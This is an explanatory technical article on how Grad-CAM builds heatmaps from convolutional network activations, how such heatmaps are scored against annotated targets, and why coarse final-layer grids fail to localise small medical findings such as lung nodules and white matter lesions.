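# Why Grad-CAM struggles to localise small and low-level image features

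## How does Grad-CAM turn activations into a heatmap?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) shows which parts of an image raised a neural network's score for a given answer. It produces a heatmap, usually drawn in colour over the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* for networks that sort photographs into categories such as "tiger cat", and it has since become common in medicine. For example, Jaheen (2026) points out in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* that readers of mammograms take a bright patch over a lesion as evidence that the classifier's malignancy score is based on the cancer.

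Grad-CAM's heatmap begins as a coarse grid, often only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 squares for the whole image. Unlike a cat, which fills many squares, a speck of calcium in a breast may fill only a small part of one. Grad-CAM often misplaces such findings, partly because of how it calculates the heatmap.

### Layers, channels and cells

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, that give brightness, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids. An image classifier takes these numbers as input and outputs one number for each of its categories. A convolutional neural network does this through a sequence of layers, most of them convolutional.

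A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small square of numbers, often 3 by 3. The layer lays a filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each filter number by the input number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. A filter with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right gives a large sum at vertical edges where the picture goes from dark to bright, left to right. Training adjusts the filter numbers until the network classifies its example images well.

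The sums from one filter form a new grid called a channel, or feature map, so a layer has one channel per filter. Each position on the grid is a cell, and the number in it is the cell's activation. Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer takes all these channels as input, so its filters respond to combinations of the patterns the earlier filters detected.

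Grids shrink along the way, for two or three reasons. A filter cannot slide past the border, so an input *n* cells wide and a filter *k* cells wide leave *n* − *k* + 1 positions. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook, gives the example of ten layers with 5 by 5 filters, which trim a picture of 240 by 240 pixels to 200 by 200. Designers usually prevent this loss with padding, a rim of extra cells (commonly zeros) around the input. The large reductions are deliberate. Stride is the number of positions a filter moves between one sum and the next, and a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the grid. Pooling has a similar effect: it replaces each small block of cells, say 2 by 2, with the block's maximum or average. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) treats these quantities together. For padding *p* and stride *s*, the output width is

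$$\left\lfloor \frac{n + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 .$$

ResNet-18, a widely used network, halves the width and height of its input five times, so a picture 224 pixels wide becomes a grid 7 cells wide. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 7 by 7 cells (*Towards Modality-Agnostic Medical Image Anomaly Detection*, 2026, appendix). Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture. VGG-16, an older network, has 14 by 14 cells in its last convolutional layer, each corresponding to 16 by 16 pixels.

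The block gives a cell's position, but pixels outside the block also affect its value. The region of the image that can influence a cell is its receptive field, which grows with every layer. In an example from *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), three successive 3 by 3 convolutions give a receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels, and any stride above 1 along the way makes it wider. Neighbouring cells in a deep layer therefore share most of their receptive fields. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases influence within the field follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre, so the pixels with a real effect occupy only a fraction of the field.

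After the final convolutional layer, the rest of the network condenses the channels into one number per category, called the class score. A softmax function then usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Grad-CAM uses the class score from before this conversion, because the probability of "cat" can rise when the score for "dog" falls, even if the evidence for cats hasn't changed.

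### The procedure

The gradient of the class score with respect to a cell is the change in the score divided by the small change in that cell's activation that caused it. If the gradient is 0.3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes the gradients for all cells in one pass by applying the chain rule backwards from the score.

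Grad-CAM first runs a forward pass on the image and keeps the activations $A^k_{ij}$ of one chosen layer, where *k* is the channel and *i*, *j* are the row and column of a cell. The user picks a class *c*, which need not be the highest-scoring one. A backward pass from the class score $y^c$ then gives a gradient for every cell of every channel.

The next step averages the gradients of each channel over all its *Z* cells, which leaves one number per channel, the channel weight:

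$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that stronger activation in the channel would, on average, raise the class score. The averaging discards the information about which cell had which gradient, a loss that matters more in some layers than in others. Grad-CAM then multiplies each whole channel by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

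$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The grid $L^c$ has the same size as the channels, 7 by 7 in ResNet-18. To lay it over the picture, the software enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between two cell centres with a smooth blend of the two cells' values.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU because negative totals tend to mark places that belong to other categories. They tested this on the ImageNet localisation task, in which a box around the largest bright region has to match a box drawn by a person. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Using the maximum gradient of each channel instead of the average made little difference (59.96%). Changing the backward pass so that the network's own ReLUs let through every positive gradient and no negative one raised the error to 83.95%, more than removing the final ReLU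 did.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Occlusion, an older way to find influential regions, covers each patch of the image in turn and records how far the score drops, so it needs a new forward pass for every patch. In Grad-CAM, any number that the network computes by differentiable steps can replace $y^c$, such as the log probability of a caption or, in *Towards Modality-Agnostic Medical Image Anomaly Detection*, a score for how abnormal a scan is. Any convolutional layer can supply the activations, though nearly everyone uses the final one, on the view that it best combines meaning with position.

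### An example on four cells

Take a layer with two channels of 2 by 2 cells. Channel 1 has an activation of 4 at the top left, channel 2 has an activation of 2 at the bottom right, and all other cells are 0. If the four gradients of channel 1 are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, its weight is their average, 0.5. Let the weight of channel 2 be −1. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

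and after the ReLU only the top left cell survives, with the value 2.

If both weights had been negative, the heatmap would have been all zeros. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) obtained all-zero Grad-CAM maps for some of its images and excluded those images from the analysis.

Enlarging the map spreads the surviving value. The top left cell keeps its 2 at its centre, but a pixel midway between the two upper cell centres receives 1, and the pixel at the exact centre of the picture receives 0.5, the average of all four cells. The smooth slope comes entirely from the interpolation, although it looks like detail. Software commonly rescales the map before display as well, as Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) do in a short companion paper to the original. If the rescaling sets the highest value to 1, maps with peaks of 2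 and 0.002 can look identical.

### The older method, CAM

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for networks with one particular ending. In these networks the final layer feeds into global average pooling, which replaces each channel with the mean of its cells. A linear classifier then multiplies each mean by a learned weight $w_k^c$ and adds the products. Leaving aside a constant term, and with $m_k$ for the mean of channel *k*, the class score is

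$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\, m_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big) .$$

The second form only writes out the means and reorders the sum, but this splits the score into one contribution per cell. The CAM heatmap is the grid of these contributions, $\sum_k w_k^c A^k$, enlarged to the size of the image. Many networks of the time instead ended in fully connected layers, where every output depends on every cell. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Grad-CAM works on these networks without removing layers or retraining.

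Where a network does have the CAM ending, the two methods agree. Differentiating the formula above gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

for every cell of channel *k*. The average of *Z* equal numbers is that same number, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. The Grad-CAM map is then the CAM map divided by *Z*, with the negative values removed, and rescaling for display cancels the division. ResNet-18 ends in global average pooling, and with a linear classifier on top, Grad-CAM at its final layer is CAM plus a ReLU. In that setting the averaging of gradients loses nothing, because there was no variation to lose.

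The ReLU hides evidence against the class, so a bright patch in the heatmap shows where support for the class lies but not how strong the final score is. If the layer in the four-cell example fed a CAM ending, *Z* would be 4 and the classifier's weights would be 2 and −4. The channel means are 1 and 0.5, so the evidence for and against the class would cancel, giving a score of 2 − 2 = 0. The heatmap would still have a bright top left corner.

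### Scoring a heatmap against a known target

To check whether a heatmap coincides with an object or a lesion, researchers compare it with an outline of the target, usually drawn by a person. Four rules for making this comparison recur in studies of Grad-CAM.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit when the heatmap's highest point falls inside the target. Accuracy is the share of hits. The original version added a 15-pixel margin around every target to avoid penalising maps only 7 cells across. This greatly enlarges small targets. A square 10 pixels wide becomes one 40 pixels wide, with sixteen times the area. Guessing can also score well. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, whose photographs tend to have large, central objects, and 27.7% on COCO, whose pictures are more crowded. Jaheen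 therefore reports a chance level for each mammogram, calculated as the area of the lesion with a 5 mm margin divided by the area of the breast.

The pointing game uses only the heatmap's peak, whereas mass inside the target is the sum of the heatmap values within the target's outline divided by the sum over the entire image. Arras and colleagues call this relevance mass accuracy, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists it as the energy-based pointing game. The score depends heavily on the size of the target. In *MalariAI* (2026), which classifies parasites in cropped pictures of single blood cells, the heatmaps had about 83% of their mass inside the annotated box, but the box filled 83.4% of the crop, so the score differed from that of a completely uniform map by only 0.0003.

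Lift corrects for this. It divides the mass inside the target by the target's share of the image:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{share of heatmap mass inside the target}}{\text{share of image area inside the target}}$$

A uniform map has a lift of 1 whatever the size of the target, and the *MalariAI* maps score almost exactly 1. If a lesion covers 2% of an image and receives 10% of the mass, the lift is 5. A perfect map would reach a lift of 50 on that lesion but only 1.2 on the blood cells, so high values are comparable only between targets of similar size. Jaheen uses a related quantity, the energy lift, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the average heatmap value inside the lesion to the average outside. A uniform map has an energy lift of 0, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. The lesion with 10% of the mass would score about 2.4 bits.

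To compute intersection over union (IoU), one first keeps only the heatmap's highest values, which gives a region with a definite edge. IoU is the area shared by this region and the target, divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The result depends on how much of the heatmap is kept. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for checking heatmaps of colonoscopy images, keeps the top 20% of pixels, while *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, keeps the top 25%. Keeping a fixed share limits the IoU that small targets can reach. If the kept region covers 20% of the image and the lesion covers 1%, IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even when the region contains the whole lesion. *endoExplain* reports how often IoU falls below 0.10, which always happens for lesions smaller than 2% of the frame, however good the heatmap is.

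Enlarging the heatmap affects these scores even though the network and its activations are unchanged. If the target in the four-cell example is exactly the top left quarter of the picture, all the mass lies inside it on the original grid and the lift is 4, the maximum. After bilinear interpolation, about 77% of the mass remains inside and the lift drops to about 3.1, but the pointing game still counts a hit.

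### Localisation and faithfulness

All four measures assess localisation, or how closely a heatmap matches the target's location. They don't measure faithfulness, which is how well the heatmap reflects what the network used, whether or not that lies on the target. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) and *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) list the two as distinct categories of explanation quality.

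A heatmap can correctly show what a network relied on and still miss the target, if the network relied on something else. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. These maps would fail any localisation test that used an outline of the stethoscope or the white coat as the target. But they were probably right about what the network used, because accuracy on a balanced test rose from 82% to 90% after the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that the misses in a pointing game may be the most informative cases, since they can reveal a classifier that relies on the background. Conversely, a map can closely match a lesion while the classifier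 relies on some other part of the image.

Testing a heatmap's faithfulness means changing the image and observing the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that traces a modified gradient back to single pixels. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest but still weak, since 1 would mean identical ordering. Occlusion is also an imperfect test. Arras and colleagues object that altered images may differ from anything in the network's training data, which can make its response to them unreliable.

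Jaheen tests three things separately on the same mammograms. The pointing game and the energy lift test whether the map locates the lesion. To test whether the map marks what the classifier uses, Jaheen replaces the most salient pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, and compares the drop in score with the drop from replacing the least salient ones. To test whether the classifier uses the lesion at all, Jaheen fills in the lesion and compares the drop in score with the drop from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This last test does not use a heatmap, so it can reveal a fault in the classifier that would be attributed to Grad-CAM if only localisation were measured.

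## Why does Grad-CAM read the last convolutional layer?

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between "high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". Earlier research had suggested that deeper channels in a network respond to more complex patterns. But the layers after the last convolutional one are often fully connected, so their values no longer correspond to particular places in the image.

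Grad-CAM needs a layer that keeps spatial positions, which rules out the fully connected layers. Earlier convolutional layers also keep positions, usually on a finer grid. The only reason to prefer the last convolutional layer over them is the idea that the evidence for a class consists of high-level patterns, such as the parts of an object.

### The original evidence

On the ImageNet localisation task, Selvaraju and colleagues drew each box around the largest region above 15% of the heatmap's maximum. With VGG-16, the error for the network's top answer was 56.51% with Grad-CAM and 57.20% with CAM. When the network could give five answers, CAM did better, with an error of 45.14% against 46.41%. Their ReLU comparison gave a higher top-answer error because it used one crop of each picture instead of ten.

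An answer in this task counts only if both the label and the box are right. The version of VGG-16 modified for CAM mislabelled 33.40% of pictures, compared with 30.38% for the version used with Grad-CAM. Among correctly labelled pictures, the box was right about 62% of the time for Grad-CAM and 64% for CAM, so Grad-CAM's small lead on the top answer comes from the better classifier. The figures show that Grad-CAM's final-layer maps can locate objects in ImageNet photographs about as well as CAM's. They don't show that other layers would do worse, because both methods used the final convolutional layer.

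Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers visually, drawing maps for the class "tiger cat" at successive layers of AlexNet, an early eight-layer network, and of VGG-16. The maps got steadily worse at layers closer to the input image. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from the last group of layers correctly located a cat and a dog, while maps from earlier groups missed them. Neighbouring layers gave similar maps, with larger changes where the grid changes size. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 showed the same trend. They reported no error rates for individual layers, and the targets were large animals.

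Their few examples with small or thin targets gave mixed results. For one image caption, the heatmap marked every kite and person, although all were fairly small. But when they used Grad-CAM maps to train a network to outline objects, the network missed some very thin bicycles, and they suggested that the 14 by 14 grid was too coarse to capture them.

### Two hidden assumptions

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, argue that choosing the final layer involves two assumptions about the target. The first is that the network builds it up step by step, from edges to shapes to object-like wholes, so that the last layer represents the whole. The second is that the target is large enough to show up on a coarse grid. They use these assumptions to explain Grad-CAM's poor results in their own experiment on brain scans.

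Their counterexample is the white matter lesion, a common sign of disease in the brain's deeper tissue. On the type of scan they used, such a lesion is little more than a group of unusually bright voxels (3D pixels). It can be tiny, and it has no parts comparable to a cat's ears and legs. In principle, a single filter in the first layer could detect it by subtracting a fixed threshold from each voxel's brightness and using a ReLU to set anything below the threshold to zero. Averaging that channel would then give a rough estimate of how much lesion tissue the brain contains, without a hierarchy of features.

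The two assumptions can fail separately. A distant bicycle has wheels, a frame and handlebars, so it fits the first assumption, but its thin tubes may be lost on the grid. A faint tint over half a picture is large enough for any grid but has no parts to compose. A small lesion violates both assumptions, so we can't determine from a bad heatmap of a lesion alone which one is responsible.

### Do classifiers build objects from simple parts?

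The classic evidence for a hierarchy of features comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). In a network with five convolutional layers, Zeiler and Fergus found the images that most strongly activated a given channel. For each image, they set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the layer operations in reverse, down to the pixels, to recover the pattern behind the activation. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and channels in the third to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer channels responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels to entire objects such as keyboards and dogs. There were exceptions, such as a fifth-layer channel that responded to the grass in the background of images that otherwise seemed to have little in common.

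Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced this inspection with a count. For each channel, they kept the top 0.5% of its activations across a large set of images, enlarged the resulting regions to image size and compared them with outlines of 1,197 labelled concepts. A channel counted as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeded 0.04. Human raters also described the channels. The table shows how many channels in each of the five convolutional layers of a scene-classifying AlexNet had a meaning the raters agreed on.

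| Layer | Channels with an agreed meaning | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 channels in the first layer but only 35 of the 194 in the last, so simple features become much less common but don't disappear. The labels are also loose, since an IoU of 0.04 is a very low threshold for calling a channel an "object detector". *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the method, reports that raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth layer and only 37% in the first.

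A channel that responds to dogs might respond to their fur rather than their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested shape against texture with images that combine the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings matched the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture is not built into the architecture.

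*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, which classify images from small patches. BagNets replace most of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which keeps the receptive field of each final-layer cell small. A linear classifier scores each patch separately, and the network averages the scores regardless of where the patches lie. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right label was among the top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels gave 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet. Ordinary networks can also classify many images without global shape. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures into textures that destroyed the global shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

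Researchers dispute whether these local features should be called texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the images with conflicting cues also had the texture all over the background, which gave it an advantage. They add that a forced choice shows which cue a network favours when cues conflict, rather than which cue it depends on. They instead removed one cue at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, though modern training raised that figure to 62%. They also found that reliance on each cue varies by field, with medical imaging models depending more on colour.

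These studies reach different conclusions about texture, but none suggests that a standard classifier has to combine features into a complete cat. Much of what it uses fits into a patch 30 to 40 pixels wide, about the size of the image block corresponding to one cell in ResNet-18's final convolutional layer. Grad-CAM can still do well on photographs, because fur and ears lie on the cat and a large cat fills many cells. Its success there is weak evidence for the first assumption, because it could equally come from simple local features that happen to cover a large object.

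### What must reach the final layer

If an ordinary classifier uses low-level evidence, that evidence can't exist only in the earlier layers. The class score depends on the image only through the activations of the last convolutional layer, so two scans with identical activations there get identical scores. A white matter lesion that changes the score must therefore change those activations too, however simple the lesion is.

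But the change need not occur in the cell over the lesion. In a network with the CAM ending, the score depends only on the mean of each channel. If the activation of 4 in channel 1 of the earlier four-cell example moves from the top left to the bottom left, the mean is still 1 and the score is the same, but the bright patch in the heatmap moves with it. Training on class labels alone does not directly penalise the network for moving evidence. The small filters keep evidence roughly in place, but less tightly as receptive fields grow with depth. Brendel and Bethge similarly object that CAM's final-layer features draw on the whole image, so it is unclear how positions in the heatmap relate to positions in the picture.

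### Does position survive to the last layer?

The most recent evidence comes mainly from vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and keep a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, a step called attention can add information from any patch to any other. The models discussed here keep the same grid of patches from the first layer to the last, so if information about position fades in deeper layers, a shrinking grid cannot be the cause.

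Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, tested a 12-layer transformer trained only to classify images. For each layer, Sanghavi trained a small linear model to predict, from that layer's values for a single patch, whether an object's outline crosses the patch. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect model and about 0.34 for guessing, rose from 0.456 before the first layer to 0.833 at layer 5, then fell to 0.617 at the last layer. A transformer with random weights scored about 0.59 at the last layer, so by then the linear model could recover from each patch almost nothing the network had learned about outlines. Estimates of each patch's distance from the camera were best at layer 8 and also got worse by the last layer.

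Larger models show a similar pattern. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained a 50-layer transformer to match images with captions, then tested each layer's features on other tasks. Layer 32 scored highest at tracking objects through a video, with 56.8 against 42.8 for the last layer. They explained that up to layer 32, each patch took in information mostly from its surroundings. From layer 33, a few background patches became "global tokens" that every other patch attended to, so information about the whole image collected at positions unrelated to what it described. In *SpaRRTa* (2026), a test of how well models recognise spatial relations between objects, accuracy peaked at layers 18 to 20 of 24. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a study of vision-language benchmarks, found that the differences between image regions had largely disappeared by layer 23.

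A network's last layer can still keep positional information. In tests by Bolya and colleagues, the larger version of DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels or captions, tracked objects best with its last layer. When they retrained their own model to preserve local detail, its last layer also became its best for tracking, with a score of 61.5. Whether a network keeps positional information seems to depend on its training objective, and classification does not directly reward keeping it.

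These results apply only partly to Grad-CAM. Convolutional networks lack the long-range attention that creates global tokens, so information about an image region should stay closer to its original position in the grid. None of the four studies tested heatmaps, and a linear model can show that a layer contains information but not that the classifier uses it. The results do refute the general idea that the deepest layer with a grid is automatically the best source of spatial detail.

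### Evidence without a channel of its own

Low-level evidence may also lack its own channel in the final layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues showed that a network does not need one channel per concept. They applied a random rotation to a layer's channels, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them without losing information. The mixtures matched far fewer human concepts but were just as useful for telling classes apart.

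For Grad-CAM this matters less than it might seem. Write the activations of one cell as a list $A$, the channel weights as a list $\alpha$, and the rotation as a matrix $Q$. Rotating the channels turns $A$ into $QA$. If the rest of the network undoes the rotation, so that the score stays the same, the gradients and their averages rotate in the same way and $\alpha$ becomes $Q\alpha$. The weighted sum for the cell is then

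$$(Q\alpha)^\top (QA) = \alpha^\top Q^\top Q A = \alpha^\top A ,$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix for any rotation. The heatmap is exactly the same. Grad-CAM adds up all channels anyway, so it can show a lesion whose evidence is spread over fifty of them. The difficulty is that the sum also includes everything else in the cell. If the lesion contributes 2 to a cell and the healthy tissue around it contributes −3, the total is −1 and the ReLU removes it.

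A lesion can even raise the score by reducing an activation. Suppose a layer with four cells and a CAM ending has a single channel, which responds to healthy tissue and has a weight of −1 for the class "diseased". In a healthy scan, the channel has an activation of 3 in every cell, so the score is −3. A lesion at the top left reduces the activation there to 0, which lowers the mean to 2.25 and raises the score to −2.25. But the weighted sum is 0 at the top left and −3 in the other three cells, so the heatmap is blank after the ReLU. The lesion changed both the score and the activation in the correct cell, but Grad-CAM cannot display evidence that consists of a missing activation.

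## How small can a target be before the final map cannot place it?

Using the final layer also assumes that the target is large enough to show on a coarse grid. Simple arithmetic on the sizes of the target and the grid can test this assumption before anyone computes a heatmap.

### Counting cells

If a target covers a fraction *r* of the image, and the layer's grid has *H* rows and *W* columns, the target occupies about

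$$n = r H W$$

cells. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, propose this count as a way to decide which layers a heatmap should use. A face that fills 30% of a photograph occupies about 15 of the 49 cells in ResNet-18's final layer, while a tumour that fills 1% of a scan occupies half a cell. The fraction refers to the picture that the network receives, so cropping away empty background helps. Halving the width and height of the field of view quadruples the count.

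Interpolation cannot restore detail that the cells lack. If a lesion moves from the left half of a block to the right half and the cell values stay the same, the heatmap does not change.

### Where the peak can fall

Bilinear interpolation only blends neighbouring cell values, so no pixel can exceed the largest of them, and the enlarged heatmap peaks at a cell centre. (In an edge cell, the peak can extend from the centre to the border, because there is no further cell to blend with.) A ResNet-18 heatmap can therefore peak at only 49 places, 32 pixels apart. If a small target lies between them, it counts as a miss in the pointing game, whatever the channel weights are.

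If a target fits inside one cell and is equally likely to lie anywhere relative to the grid, the probability that it contains a cell centre equals the count *n*. A tumour with half the area of a cell can therefore score a hit in at most half of its possible positions.

A square target one cell wide always contains a block's centre, but the map's peak can still fall outside the target. Suppose each cell's value is proportional to the fraction of its block that the target covers. If the target is centred almost exactly where four blocks meet, it covers about a quarter of each and contains only one of their four centres. The four values are nearly equal, so a small disturbance can move the peak to one of the three centres outside the target.

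A square two cells wide avoids this problem. Wherever it lies, it completely covers at least one block and covers at most half of any block whose centre is outside it. The highest-valued cell inside the target therefore has at least twice the value of any cell centred outside it. This gives a threshold of 2 × 2 = 4 cells for a reliable hit.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reach the same number with a looser argument. They note that a stretch two cells long always contains a cell centre, but one cell is enough for that. They also say the threshold rests on a geometric argument rather than a theorem, because real targets are not rectangles aligned with the grid.

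By the same reasoning, a target in three dimensions needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, but a small target fills fewer cells than it does in two. A lesion one tenth as wide as the scan in each direction fills 1% of a slice, or 0.49 cells on a 7 by 7 grid, but only 0.1% of the volume, or 0.34 cells on a 7 by 7 by 7 grid. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most common choice. They warn that the shrinking grids of 3D networks can hide small lesions even when the network processes the whole volume.

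### A lung nodule on four grids

A lung nodule that covers 0.5% of a chest image has an area of about 250 pixels, roughly 16 by 16, when the input is 224 pixels wide. The table shows how many cells the nodule occupies on different grids, and how large a target would have to be to fill four cells.

| Input width (pixels) | Grid | Cell width (pixels) | Cells occupied by the nodule | Share of the image that fills four cells |
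|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 0.25 | 8.2% |
| 224 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 0.98 | 2.0% |
| 224 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 3.9 | 0.51% |
| 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 32 | 5.1 | 0.39% |

On the 7 by 7 grid of ResNet-18's final layer, the nodule contains a cell centre in only about a quarter of its possible positions. Even with ideal weights, Grad-CAM would miss it in the other three quarters. On a 14 by 14 grid, like that of VGG-16's final layer, the nodule is about as large as one cell, so the result still depends on how it lines up with the grid. The nodule covers close to four cells only on the 28 by 28 grid, which in ResNet-18 belongs to a much earlier layer.

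The last row shows the effect of a larger input. ResNet-18 divides the width by 32 whatever the size of the picture, so an input 1,024 pixels wide gives a final grid of 32 by 32. The nodule still covers 0.5% of the image, but it is now about 72 pixels wide and occupies five cells. Enlarging a 224-pixel picture to this size would raise the count just as much, but only a scan recorded at the higher resolution would add detail. If the network was trained on 224-pixel pictures, the nodules would also be more than four times as wide as those in its training data.

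### Receptive fields wider than a cell

Each cell's receptive field is much wider than the block of pixels the count assigns to it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate a width of 483 pixels for the final layer of ResNet-50, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. In principle, any cell near the middle of the grid can respond to a nodule anywhere in the image.

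In practice, only the central part of the field, the effective receptive field, has much influence. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* measures it by calculating how strongly the activation of the central cell in the final 7 by 7 grid, averaged over all channels, depends on each pixel of the image. Averaged over many photographs of birds, this dependence forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of 62 to 65 pixels for ResNet-50 and 74 to 77 for ResNet-18. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) found 32 to 33 pixels for VGG-16, whose cells are half as wide.

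In both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the standard deviation of a cell's sensitivity is about two cell widths. On a bell curve of that width, only about 4% of the cell's total sensitivity falls on its own block, and a pixel one cell width from the centre has 88% as much influence as a pixel at the centre. A nodule could therefore activate a neighbouring cell almost as strongly as its own, which would displace the peak by a cell or spread the response over several. However, these measurements are averages over all channels and many images, so a single channel's response to a particular lesion may be sharper.

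*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* proves that, in a simple stack of layers, the width of the effective field grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. Training also widened the effective field of a ResNet for street scenes from about 100 pixels across to about 150, compared with a full field of 505. The effective field does not grow steadily with depth in the *Dead Pixel* measurements of trained ResNets. ResNet-152 has a full field of 1,451 pixels, but its effective field has a standard deviation of only 59 to 61 pixels.

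This helps with large inputs, because the effective field then covers a smaller part of the image. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) measured ResNet-101 on images 1,024 pixels wide and found that 99% of the influence came from a central area that made up 23% of the image. Earlier layers also have narrower fields. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports that the effective field of ResNet-50 widens by a factor of 2.29 on average each time the grid halves. Moving to an earlier grid therefore narrows the field slightly more than it narrows the cell.

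A cell's receptive field may also be off-centre from the cell's block. Software usually draws each value at the middle of the block, but the field's centre depends on the padding and filter sizes, according to formulas from Araujo and colleagues. On the 7 by 7 grid after VGG-16's last pooling step, the top left cell's field is centred 15.5 pixels from the left and top edges, which is the middle of its 32-pixel block. In their version of ResNet-50, it is centred only 2 pixels from those edges, so a heatmap would appear about 13 pixels too far right and too far down, nearly the width of the nodule in the example. In their version of MobileNet, a small network for phones, the centre is at 31 pixels, so a heatmap would appear too far left and too far up.

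Kim and colleagues suggest replacing bilinear interpolation by spreading each cell's value over the image as a bell curve as wide as the effective field. They also gave each cell of a channel its own weight. They then masked photographs with the heatmaps and measured how much the network's confidence fell. It fell by an average of 21.9%, compared with 46.6% for Grad-CAM, but their maps were also wider and so hid less of the picture. When both methods had to keep exactly half of the pixels, the drops were 39.9% and 47.9%. The bell curves represent the uncertainty about position more accurately, but they make the map smoother and cannot place a nodule more precisely.

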